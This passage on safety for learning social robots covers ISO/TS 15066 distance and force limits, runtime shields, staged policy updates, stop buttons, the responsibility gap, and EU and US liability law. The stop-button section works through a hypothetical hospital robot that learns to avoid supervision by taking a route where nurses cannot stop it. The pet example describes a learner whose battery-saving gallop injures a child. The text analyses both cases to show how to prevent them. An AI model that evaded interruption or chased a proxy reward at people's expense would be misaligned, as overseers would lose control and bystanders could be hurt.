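This limit rules out a handshake, which requires a gap of zero. Slowing down further would not help, because a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 0.28 m in the 0.2 s before the robot reacts. The robot therefore must not move at all when someone walking towards it is within 28 cm. It could hold out its hand while the visitor was still far away, freeze, and let the visitor take the hand, but it could not close its fingers or shake.

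Engineers call this kind of limit speed and separation monitoring. *ANNIE* (2025) describes it as one of four ways of working with people in ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that share a workspace with humans. *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar et al., 2019) applied the specification's formula to an industrial arm that moved at up to 1 m/s. The arm reacted in 0.1 seconds and took another 0.43 seconds to stop. Because it stopped so quickly, the required gap was only 1.17 m, even for a person walking at 1.6 m/s.

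The designers have to specify the robot's reaction time, its braking and the fastest approach they expect from a person. The limit fails if someone runs, a wet floor weakens braking or the sensors miss a person. Very cautious values can make the robot stop unnecessarily. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, note that standard systems stop unnecessarily because they assume people move at a constant velocity. Their method also measures how people speed up and slow down, and uses this to predict how close they would get during an emergency stop.

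### Limits that allow touch

ISO/TS 15066 also includes power and force limiting, which permits contact but restricts how hard it can be. Svarny and colleagues calculated the highest safe speed for their arm if it struck someone in the chest:

v = F / √(μK)

F is the largest permitted force, here 240 newtons on one square centimetre of skin. K is the stiffness of the chest, 25,000 newtons per metre. The mass μ combines half the arm's 23.9 kg with 40 kg for the person, which gives 9.2 kg. The maximum speed is then 240 / √(9.2 × 25,000), or about 0.50 m/s, and the researchers chose 0.42 m/s to be safe. Other parts of the body have their own values, so a designer could calculate a speed for handshakes in the same way.

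The specification allows no contact between a moving robot and a person's head. In the researchers' most efficient arrangement, the arm slowed when any part of a person's upper body came near, but stopped only if the head came within 60 cm. A greeting robot with this rule might have to stop whenever a small child stood in front of its outstretched hand.

A safe speed also depends on whether the person can move away. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) cite experiments in which the safe force was up to 20 times higher for people who could move freely than for people trapped against something. They also criticise a rule in a related standard that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe, because a heavy robot can exceed the force limits even at that speed and the rule assumes that the robot has no sharp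 edges.

### A shield, step by step

These limits have to be enforced while the learned policy is choosing actions. A shield does this by checking each proposed action and replacing any that would break a limit. The shield that Thumm and colleagues designed for robot arms repeats four steps many times a second.

1. The policy proposes an action. The shield turns it into a short movement followed by a complete emergency stop.
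2. The shield calculates all the space the arm could occupy during the movement and the stop, and all the space that each part of a person's body could reach in that time at up to 1.6 m/s.
3. If the two spaces do not overlap, the movement passes. If they do, it passes only if the arm's energy on contact would be below the injury limit for that part of the body. The limit is lower if the arm could trap the person.
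4. If the movement passes, the arm carries it out. Otherwise, it carries out the emergency stop attached to the last movement that passed.

The arm starts at rest and never begins a movement without a checked way of stopping, so it can always reach a safe state. This argument holds for any policy, whether it is a trained network or a random number generator.

The shield depends on assumptions about people. The sensors must locate each person within a known margin of error, and nobody may approach faster than 1.6 m/s or move into the arm in a way that hurts them. Some of the rushing pedestrians that Yao and colleagues simulated walked at up to 2 m/s, which would exceed that speed limit. The shield also uses body measurements that cover 95% of people and relies on someone to report when an unusually large person is nearby.

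Recent tests show that shields can be very effective at preventing collisions with obstacles. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a real robot had no collisions in 18 runs with a shield, but collided in 27.8% of runs without one. The robot completed its task in 61.1% of runs with or without the shield, which intervened at only 7.8% of time steps. But after only 18 runs, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15%, by the calculation used for harmless encounters.

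*CarryOn* (2026) reports an even larger effect. A real robot had learned to move carrots with nothing in its way. When the researchers added an obstacle, it completed none of 20 attempts without contact, but with a shield it completed all 20 that way. The same shield did less well in other tests, where 17.2% of episodes with one policy and 26.1% with another still had at least one violation.

People are harder to avoid than obstacles because they move. In *EvoPlan* (2026), 38% of one simulated robot's episodes ended in a collision with a person when it had no shield. A shield prevented at least 82% of the collisions in which the robot was driving towards someone in front of it and could have avoided contact by stopping. Stopping helps less when a person's path crosses the robot's from the side or behind, because the person may keep walking. In those cases, the shield prevented only 35% of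 collisions for one policy and 76% for another.

A shield can also protect people during training. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the designers must supply a model of the environment, a statement of what must not happen and the largest risk they will accept. A program then calculates the risk of every action in every state and removes the actions that are too risky before the learner can choose one. The demonstrations take place in small grid worlds, where a program can list all the states, but nobody has such a list for a café.

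This kind of protection does not necessarily make the policy itself safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), a shield prevented every violation at the end of training, but the policy was still unsafe on its own. If a sensor fails or a technician switches the shield off, such a policy cannot be relied on to keep the robot safe.

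### Releasing an update with a way back

Engineers can correct a frozen policy without letting the robot change in public by training a copy on the robot's recent experience and releasing it in stages. They first test the copy on stored scenes, including every scene in which an earlier version failed, in case the new training has undone an earlier fix. Then they install it on one robot with staff nearby, and only later on the others. They keep the old weights so they can restore them within minutes.

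Before a trial, the engineers should decide what counts as passing and what result will make them return to the previous version. Otherwise, they may be tempted to explain away bad results. A short trial can still miss a serious fault. If a new version frightens 2% of visitors, a trial with 100 visitors has about a 13% chance of frightening none of them (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). With 300 visitors, the chance is about 0.2%.

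Restoring the old weights resets only the robot's policy. People who had a bad experience may still avoid the robot, and the old policy may no longer suit its current visitors.

A shield that does not learn makes updates to the policy less risky. Its guarantee does not depend on the policy's weights, so engineers can change the weights every night without proving the guarantee again. They still have to retest everything the shield does not cover, such as the robot's politeness.

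### The stop button and what it teaches

A supervisor can see things that no sensor measures, such as a visitor looking for a way out of a conversation. But people react slowly. If a supervisor needs one second to notice a problem and press the button, the robot in the stopping example travels another metre before braking, so it needs 1.7 m to stop instead of 0.7 m. The button is therefore a poor defence against collisions, but it works better against behaviour that gets worse over several seconds.

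Someone has to specify who may press the stop button and what the robot does next. Standing still is usually safe for a robot in a corridor, unless it is blocking a fire exit. A robot helping someone out of a chair may need to lower them before it stops, because stopping halfway could leave them hanging from its arms.

Stopping a robot can also affect what it learns. Suppose a hospital robot earns 1 point for delivering a parcel, with a discount factor of 0.9. The short route passes the nurses' desk and takes two steps, so its return is 0.9. A back corridor takes five steps, so its return is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, and the robot prefers the short route. Now suppose the nurses stop it on half of its trips past the desk, and each stop ends the trip without a reward. The short route's average return falls to 0.45, so the robot learns to avoid supervision by using the back corridor, where nobody stops it,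 even though nobody rewarded it for avoiding supervision.

One remedy is to treat a stop as an interruption rather than a consequence of the route. The program records that the robot stood still at the desk, then applies Q-learning. Q-learning calculates its estimates as if the best available action will come next, so the estimate for the short route stays at 0.9. Sarsa, the method that learned the safer path along the cliff, uses the action the robot actually takes next, so it would lower the estimate.

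The disadvantage is that the robot then learns nothing about why the nurses stopped it. If it had been blocking patients' beds, avoiding the desk would have been a sensible response, but with the remedy it will keep blocking the beds. A stop by itself also carries little information, as Larian and colleagues found. A nurse who adds "too close to the bed" tells the engineers much more, and they can then change the reward or add a limit.

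Shields raise the same issue whenever they replace an action. If the program records the harmless result of the replacement as the result of the dangerous action the policy proposed, the robot learns that the dangerous action is acceptable.

### Do researchers still stand by?

In 2021, Akalin and Loutfi wrote that safety constraints seemed to get little attention in social robotics. Most experiments took place in laboratories, where researchers could step in if something went wrong.

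Constrained learning and shields are now active areas of research in robot navigation, and several of the methods already run on real robots. Tests with real people remain scarce. The shields in *CarryOn* and *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* protected real robots from obstacles, *EvoPlan* used simulated people, and Gong and colleagues made ten real-world runs. Yao and colleagues tested their robot outdoors in sparse and dense crowds, but leave larger real-world experiments to future work. In 2026, Soualhi and colleagues named constrained learning as a natural next step for their own robot.

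The remark from 2021 still seems fair for conversation. When Song and colleagues tested the goodbye and two-turn rewards in the shopping mall, researchers watched each encounter live. They were there to score it rather than to guard the visitors, but their presence meant that the robot was never really alone with the public.

### Why a bruise is easier to prevent than an embarrassment

Soualhi and colleagues point out that a robot can avoid colliding with anyone and still behave in ways people find inappropriate. Limits on distance and force do not prevent this, and similar limits for social harm are difficult to write.

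A robot's stopping distance depends on speeds and positions that sensors can measure before anything goes wrong. The robot can use physics to predict what will happen, and can usually stop in time. Force limits are less certain because studies of pain and injury give widely varying results, but a designer can choose a low threshold.

Embarrassment has no comparable measurement, so a robot can't calculate how close it is to causing offence. Announcing "You forgot your tablets again" may be helpful at home and humiliating in a waiting room, and by the time the person looks embarrassed, the robot has already spoken. Stopping isn't always safe either. If a visitor holds out a hand in front of friends and the robot freezes, the freezing itself embarrasses the visitor. A shield against embarrassment would therefore need to know which replacement action was harmless, which is most of the original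 problem.

Pressure is a little easier to limit because it often involves repetition. A friendly invitation to an exercise class becomes pressure when the robot makes it for the fifth time in a day. Designers can set a strict rule such as "after a refusal, do not ask again today", which a program can check by counting invitations. But a robot can also apply pressure by looking sad or mentioning that everyone else is going. If a language model chooses the words, the designers need a filter that recognises pressure. Unlike a top speed set by the motors, a filter has an error rate, so even one that catches 98% of such remarks will let some through.

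Unwanted attachment is the hardest of these harms to limit, because it can develop over months without the robot doing anything wrong on any particular day. A care home could limit visits to 30 minutes a day, and the robot would keep to that, but this might not prevent attachment. One resident may come to depend on ten minutes a day, while another enjoys a whole hour and hardly thinks about the robot afterwards. To find out who has become attached, staff could take the robot away for a few days and see how each resident copes, but this would be most painful for the most attached residents.

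## Who answers for harm that no one could foresee?

When a robot with hand-written rules hurts someone, people can find out who wrote the rule and whether that person was careless. But if the robot learned the harmful behaviour after it was sold, its makers can reply that they never put it there and could not have known about it, and the owner can often truthfully say the same.

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that both replies can be right. The result is a responsibility gap, in which a learning machine does harm and no one can justly be held responsible for it.

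### The pet that learned to gallop

One of Matthias's cases is based on AIBO, a robot pet that Sony had sold since 1999 and that could learn new words and movements. He imagines an advanced version that keeps adjusting its walk in its owners' flat. It learns that galloping makes the battery last longer, because there is less friction with the floor. While running around, it collides with a small child and injures him.

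The argument for a gap has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if that person had control over it.
2. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between different actions in the light of them.
3. The makers and users of a machine that learns while it works cannot predict what it will do, so they lack this knowledge.
4. Therefore none of them can justly answer for what the machine does, and there is nobody else who could.

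With ordinary machines, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the user, because the user can learn from it what the machine will do. Common knowledge can take the place of a written manual. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because people don't expect candles to explode. The pet fits neither case, because the parents used it as intended and the maker's learning program worked as designed.

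Reinforcement learning matters to the third step because, as Matthias describes it, the machine keeps learning while in use. Sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower might learn to wait at floor 34 during a week-long conference there, and would have to unlearn this when it ended. They can find out what works only by trial and error, so errors are unavoidable in any such system, not merely a product flaw, and the designer has to permit them.

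Matthias also rejects statistics as an answer. Even if 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, a particular lift may not, so the statistic can't be used to decide who is responsible for a failure. Society could avoid the responsibility gap by giving up learning machines, but Matthias thinks most people would not accept that.

### Which errors does learning require?

A robot that explores must sometimes choose an action that turns out badly, but it need not be free to try everything its motors can do. The maker of the robot pet chose to reward long battery life and left the pet able to gallop.

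Suppose the pet weighs 2 kg, walks at 0.25 metres per second and gallops at 1 metre per second. Its kinetic energy, ½mv², rises from 0.0625 joules to 1 joule, so the gallop hits the child with sixteen times the energy. A maker who had capped the speed at 0.25 metres per second would have prevented the harder impact without foreseeing that the pet might gallop. The pet would still have made errors, such as shuffling in ways that wasted power, but only at or below that speed.

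A system also doesn't have to learn while it is working, as Pepper's training between sessions showed. Waiting for engineers to test each new version might be too great a drawback for the lifts, but it would not be for a robot pet.

The harder question is how precise a prediction has to be before it gives someone control. Nobody could have predicted that this pet would gallop into this child. But a company that sells self-adjusting robots to families can predict that some of them will move in ways nobody has tested, and that some will run into children. Suppose it sells 10,000 pets, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of injuring a child in a given year. Over five years, the probability that no child is injured is

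(1 − 1/20,000)⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08

The company can then be 92% sure that at least one child will be hurt. It can't tell from this which pet to recall, so Matthias is right that a frequency is no guarantee about a single machine. But the company was deciding whether to sell all 10,000, and a frequency is the sort of fact it needed for that.

### The decision to sell

Some critics deny that there is a responsibility gap, because releasing an unpredictable machine is an act that people control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, accept this argument only in some cases. A trained military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can be culpable when it unlawfully kills civilians. So can a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They are less sure that developers can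 be culpable, since developers have less power over such decisions.

An executive who approved the pet for sale, knowing its gait would keep changing and that nobody had tested the results, would be in the manager's position. Matthias partly anticipates this objection. A manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but Matthias calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. That reply is reasonable for a vehicle on Mars but weak for a toy, since the company could have sold a pet with a fixed walk.

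Still, people can take a risk responsibly and have bad luck. The company might have capped the speed, tested the pet with families for a year and warned buyers that its movements would change. The pet might then learn to rest in a dark doorway, where a child trips over it. It would be hard to say who did wrong.

Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, think society can accept cases like this. Bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and people don't insist on finding a culprit. Simpson and Müller require that the tolerated rate of failure be as low as technology allows, and that both the total risk and the risk to each person be kept to a minimum.

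Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but they think that anyone who compares learning machines to bridges is assuming what needs to be proved. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but it is still unclear how far anyone can set a similar standard for machines that learn. They also worry that experts would set the standard alone. In medical negligence cases, courts have moved away from relying only on professional opinion, partly because it can reflect the profession's interests. The same worry applies to the pet, because engineers can estimate how many bruises a livelier toy will cause but have no special authority to decide how many are acceptable.

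### Paying without being to blame

Marino and Tamburrini accept that makers may be unable to predict what a learning robot will do, but they reject the claim that responsibility always requires control. The law already holds parents responsible in some circumstances for damage their children do, and pet owners for damage their animals do. Factory owners are responsible for damage caused by their workers. Producers are held responsible for harm to consumers even when the causal link is weaker still, because whoever expects the profit should also bear the costs.

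The comparison with pet owners works badly here because the injured child lives with the owners. If the parents had to compensate their own son, the family would be no better off. The comparison would work for a neighbour's child who was visiting. The comparison with parents has a different weakness. Marino and Tamburrini describe parents who are at fault because they failed to provide adequate education, care or surveillance, whereas the pet's owners may not have known that its gait could change.

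Producer liability is a much better model, because the company profits from every robot pet and can spread the cost of accidents over all of them. If one pet in 20,000 injures someone each year and compensation averages €40,000, this adds €2 per pet per year. Setting that price doesn't require predicting the behaviour that causes an injury, but it does require estimating the injury rate, and for a new product the first estimate may be badly wrong.

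Marino and Tamburrini recognise that this reply closes only part of the gap. They treat the remaining problem as one of moral responsibility, because compensation depends on which damages society is willing to accept and how it shares the cost. They leave the moral problem unresolved. Matthias, by contrast, mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together. If the two are separated, a legislature can make the company pay for the child's treatment even if philosophers still disagree about whether anyone deserves blame.

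### Four things that can be missing

Parents whose child has been hurt usually want an explanation as well as money, and they want to know that someone will stop it happening again. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore divide the responsibility gap into four parts. The table applies their distinctions to the pet.

| Gap | What is missing | In the case of the pet |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can fairly blame | Maker and parents each have a plausible excuse |
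| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to those affected | The engineers can't tell the parents why they let the gait change |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | This arises only if, say, a public nursery bought the pet |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | The engineers attended to battery life, and nobody attended to the child |

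Even before machines could learn, large organisations spread decisions over so many people that no individual seemed culpable, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Responsibility for a robotic pet may be spread in the same way, with one company supplying the motors, another the learning program and a third the finished toy. Being able to inspect the pet's neural network wouldn't necessarily help, because the explanation might come only after the accident and only a few experts might understand it.

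Making companies pay regardless of fault can even distract from preventing harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a rich company may treat compensation as an ordinary expense, and that liability does not penalise risky behaviour until it causes provable harm. At €2 per pet, the company in the example might well decide that a better speed limiter is not worth the trouble.

Their own proposal is meaningful human control, an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. Its first condition, tracking, is that the machine and the organisation around it must respond to the reasons of the people who matter in the situation. The second, tracing, is that at least one person in the chain of design and use must understand what the machine can and cannot do, know that others may rightly hold them to account, and be able to fulfil that role.

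The pet fails both conditions. It responds to the maker's reason for saving power but not to the parents' much better reason for keeping their son safe. It fails on tracing because the parents, who know the flat, don't know that the gait can change, and the engineers, who do, don't know the flat. The company could fix this by naming an engineer to approve the range of gaits, letting that engineer stop a release, and telling parents plainly what may change.

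This is more useful than asking whom to blame after the accident, because a company can use it to decide what to arrange beforehand. But the tracing condition requires "sufficient" knowledge of the machine without specifying how much is sufficient, so the dispute about how much prediction control requires remains. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci themselves doubt that meaningful human control is possible over the most open-ended learning systems, which can reprogram themselves in ways that may not follow anyone's reasons.

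### How European law treats a product that keeps learning

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people for damage from defective products, and the injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. This is the approach Marino and Tamburrini recommend. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A 1985 law continues to govern older ones.

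A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. This makes Matthias's distinction between a feature and a flaw much less important. Parents are entitled to expect that a toy will not learn to run their children over, so the pet can be defective even if its learning program worked perfectly.

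The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be difficult with a network of several million weights. The European Union has eased this burden in three ways. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible. They must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they must also presume the defect or the link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

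Two of the manufacturer's defences resemble the argument for a responsibility gap. One is that the defect probably arose after the sale. The company might say that the pet left the factory walking and learned to gallop later. However, this defence fails if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, and the manufacturer keeps that control as long as it can send the pet updates. It also fails if the company didn't supply an update needed for safety. The company has a better chance if the pet never connects to the internet, although the parents could answer that the ability to learn a dangerous gait was there from the start.

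The other defence applies if nobody, not just the manufacturer, could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This defence comes closest to covering unforeseeable harm, but much depends on how a court describes the defect. A court could describe it as galloping on a particular day in a particular flat, which nobody could have discovered in advance, or as a learning gait with no speed limit in a family toy, which an engineer could have found on the first day. The second description seems more natural, partly because people have been discussing galloping robot pets since 2004. Member states may also keep existing laws that deny manufacturers this defence, or introduce new ones for specific kinds of product.

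Learning can also change who counts as the manufacturer. Suppose a shopping mall buys a robot, trains a new policy on it without the maker's consent and puts it to work among customers. If the change goes beyond what the maker foresaw in its risk assessment and increases the danger, the mall may become liable as if it had built the robot. It is less clear who is liable when the robot learns from the mall's customers without anyone deliberately retraining it.

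### Safety rules for machines that change themselves

Liability law applies after an accident. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery, including machinery with "self-evolving behaviour", and applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must assess the hazards that could arise from a machine's intended development, if those hazards are foreseeable when it goes on sale.

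It also has a requirement that applies even to behaviour no one foresaw. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Safety software must record data about its decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year so that authorities can check compliance.

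If these rules cover the pet, its gallop looks more like a breach than an unforeseeable accident, because the pet changed its own movement in a hazardous way. That would also help the parents, because a court must presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury that occurred. But the machinery rules exclude many household appliances covered by other European laws on electrical and radio equipment, so they might not apply to a robot pet.

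Some of the requirements fit social robots unusually well. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or facial expressions, and communicate what it is going to do and why. But the duty to communicate applies only to operators, meaning people who install, run, adjust, clean, repair or move the machine, so it does not cover a visitor whom a robot approaches in a corridor.

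The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, adds rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, understand its limits and stop it. Article 15 requires makers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data the system later learns from. The greeting robot that favours people from the garden door could get stuck in such a loop, because it would collect experience only from them.

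The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves Articles 14 and 15 unchanged but changes which products they apply to. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. For a year and a half, the machinery rules on self-evolving behaviour will apply without the additional requirements on oversight and feedback loops.

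The amendment also clarifies what counts as a safety component, which helps to decide whether a system is high-risk. Software used only for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a program that adjusts a robot pet's gait to save battery is meant to optimise performance, but it could still count as a safety component because a child may get hurt if it fails.

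### Foreseeability in American law

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. Many courts draw on the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of the law. Under its main test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Other courts rely at least partly on what consumers expect, which is closer to the European test.

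Under the restatement, the injured child's lawyers would point to a speed limiter as the reasonable alternative. They would also have to show that the risk was foreseeable, whereas in Europe the manufacturer has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. The American test therefore makes it easier for a company to argue that it could not have predicted the robot's behaviour. The company could still lose, because the lawyers need only show that fast, untested movement around children was a foreseeable danger.

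Criminal liability is harder to establish. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who argues that the unpredictable behaviour of AI may undermine the usual assumptions about intention, knowledge and foreseeability in American law. A prosecutor who had to prove that an engineer knew the pet might injure a child would have a much harder case than the child's lawyers.

### Harm without a claim

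For physical injuries from robots on sale in Europe, the new rules remove most of the practical problem that Matthias described. An injured child can receive compensation even if nobody predicted the gallop. The problem remains in a much smaller class of cases, where nobody could have discovered the defect and national law allows the manufacturer to use that as a defence.

The rules are not meant to identify who is to blame. Often someone will be, such as a manager who ignored a test report or an engineer who removed a speed limit to save power. If everyone took reasonable care, no one is to blame, just as when a well-built bridge collapses. This lack of blame becomes more troubling if companies use the complexity of learning as an excuse for not having looked for risks.

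Some injuries also fall outside the directive. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on sale, unless someone has substantially modified it, so a person injured by a robot that learns a dangerous habit in its eleventh year may have no claim under the directive. The directive also covers only products supplied or first used in the course of a commercial activity, so it may not apply when a university team tries out its own robot in a cafeteria. An injured visitor would then have to rely on national law and, where that law requires proof of negligence, show what the researchers should have foreseen.

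The directive's largest omission is the kind of harm that social robots are most likely to cause. It limits compensation to death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, and psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised. Without a diagnosed illness, someone whom a robot humiliates in a waiting room has no claim, and neither does a care-home resident who gradually loses interest in other people because the robot always seems pleased to see them.
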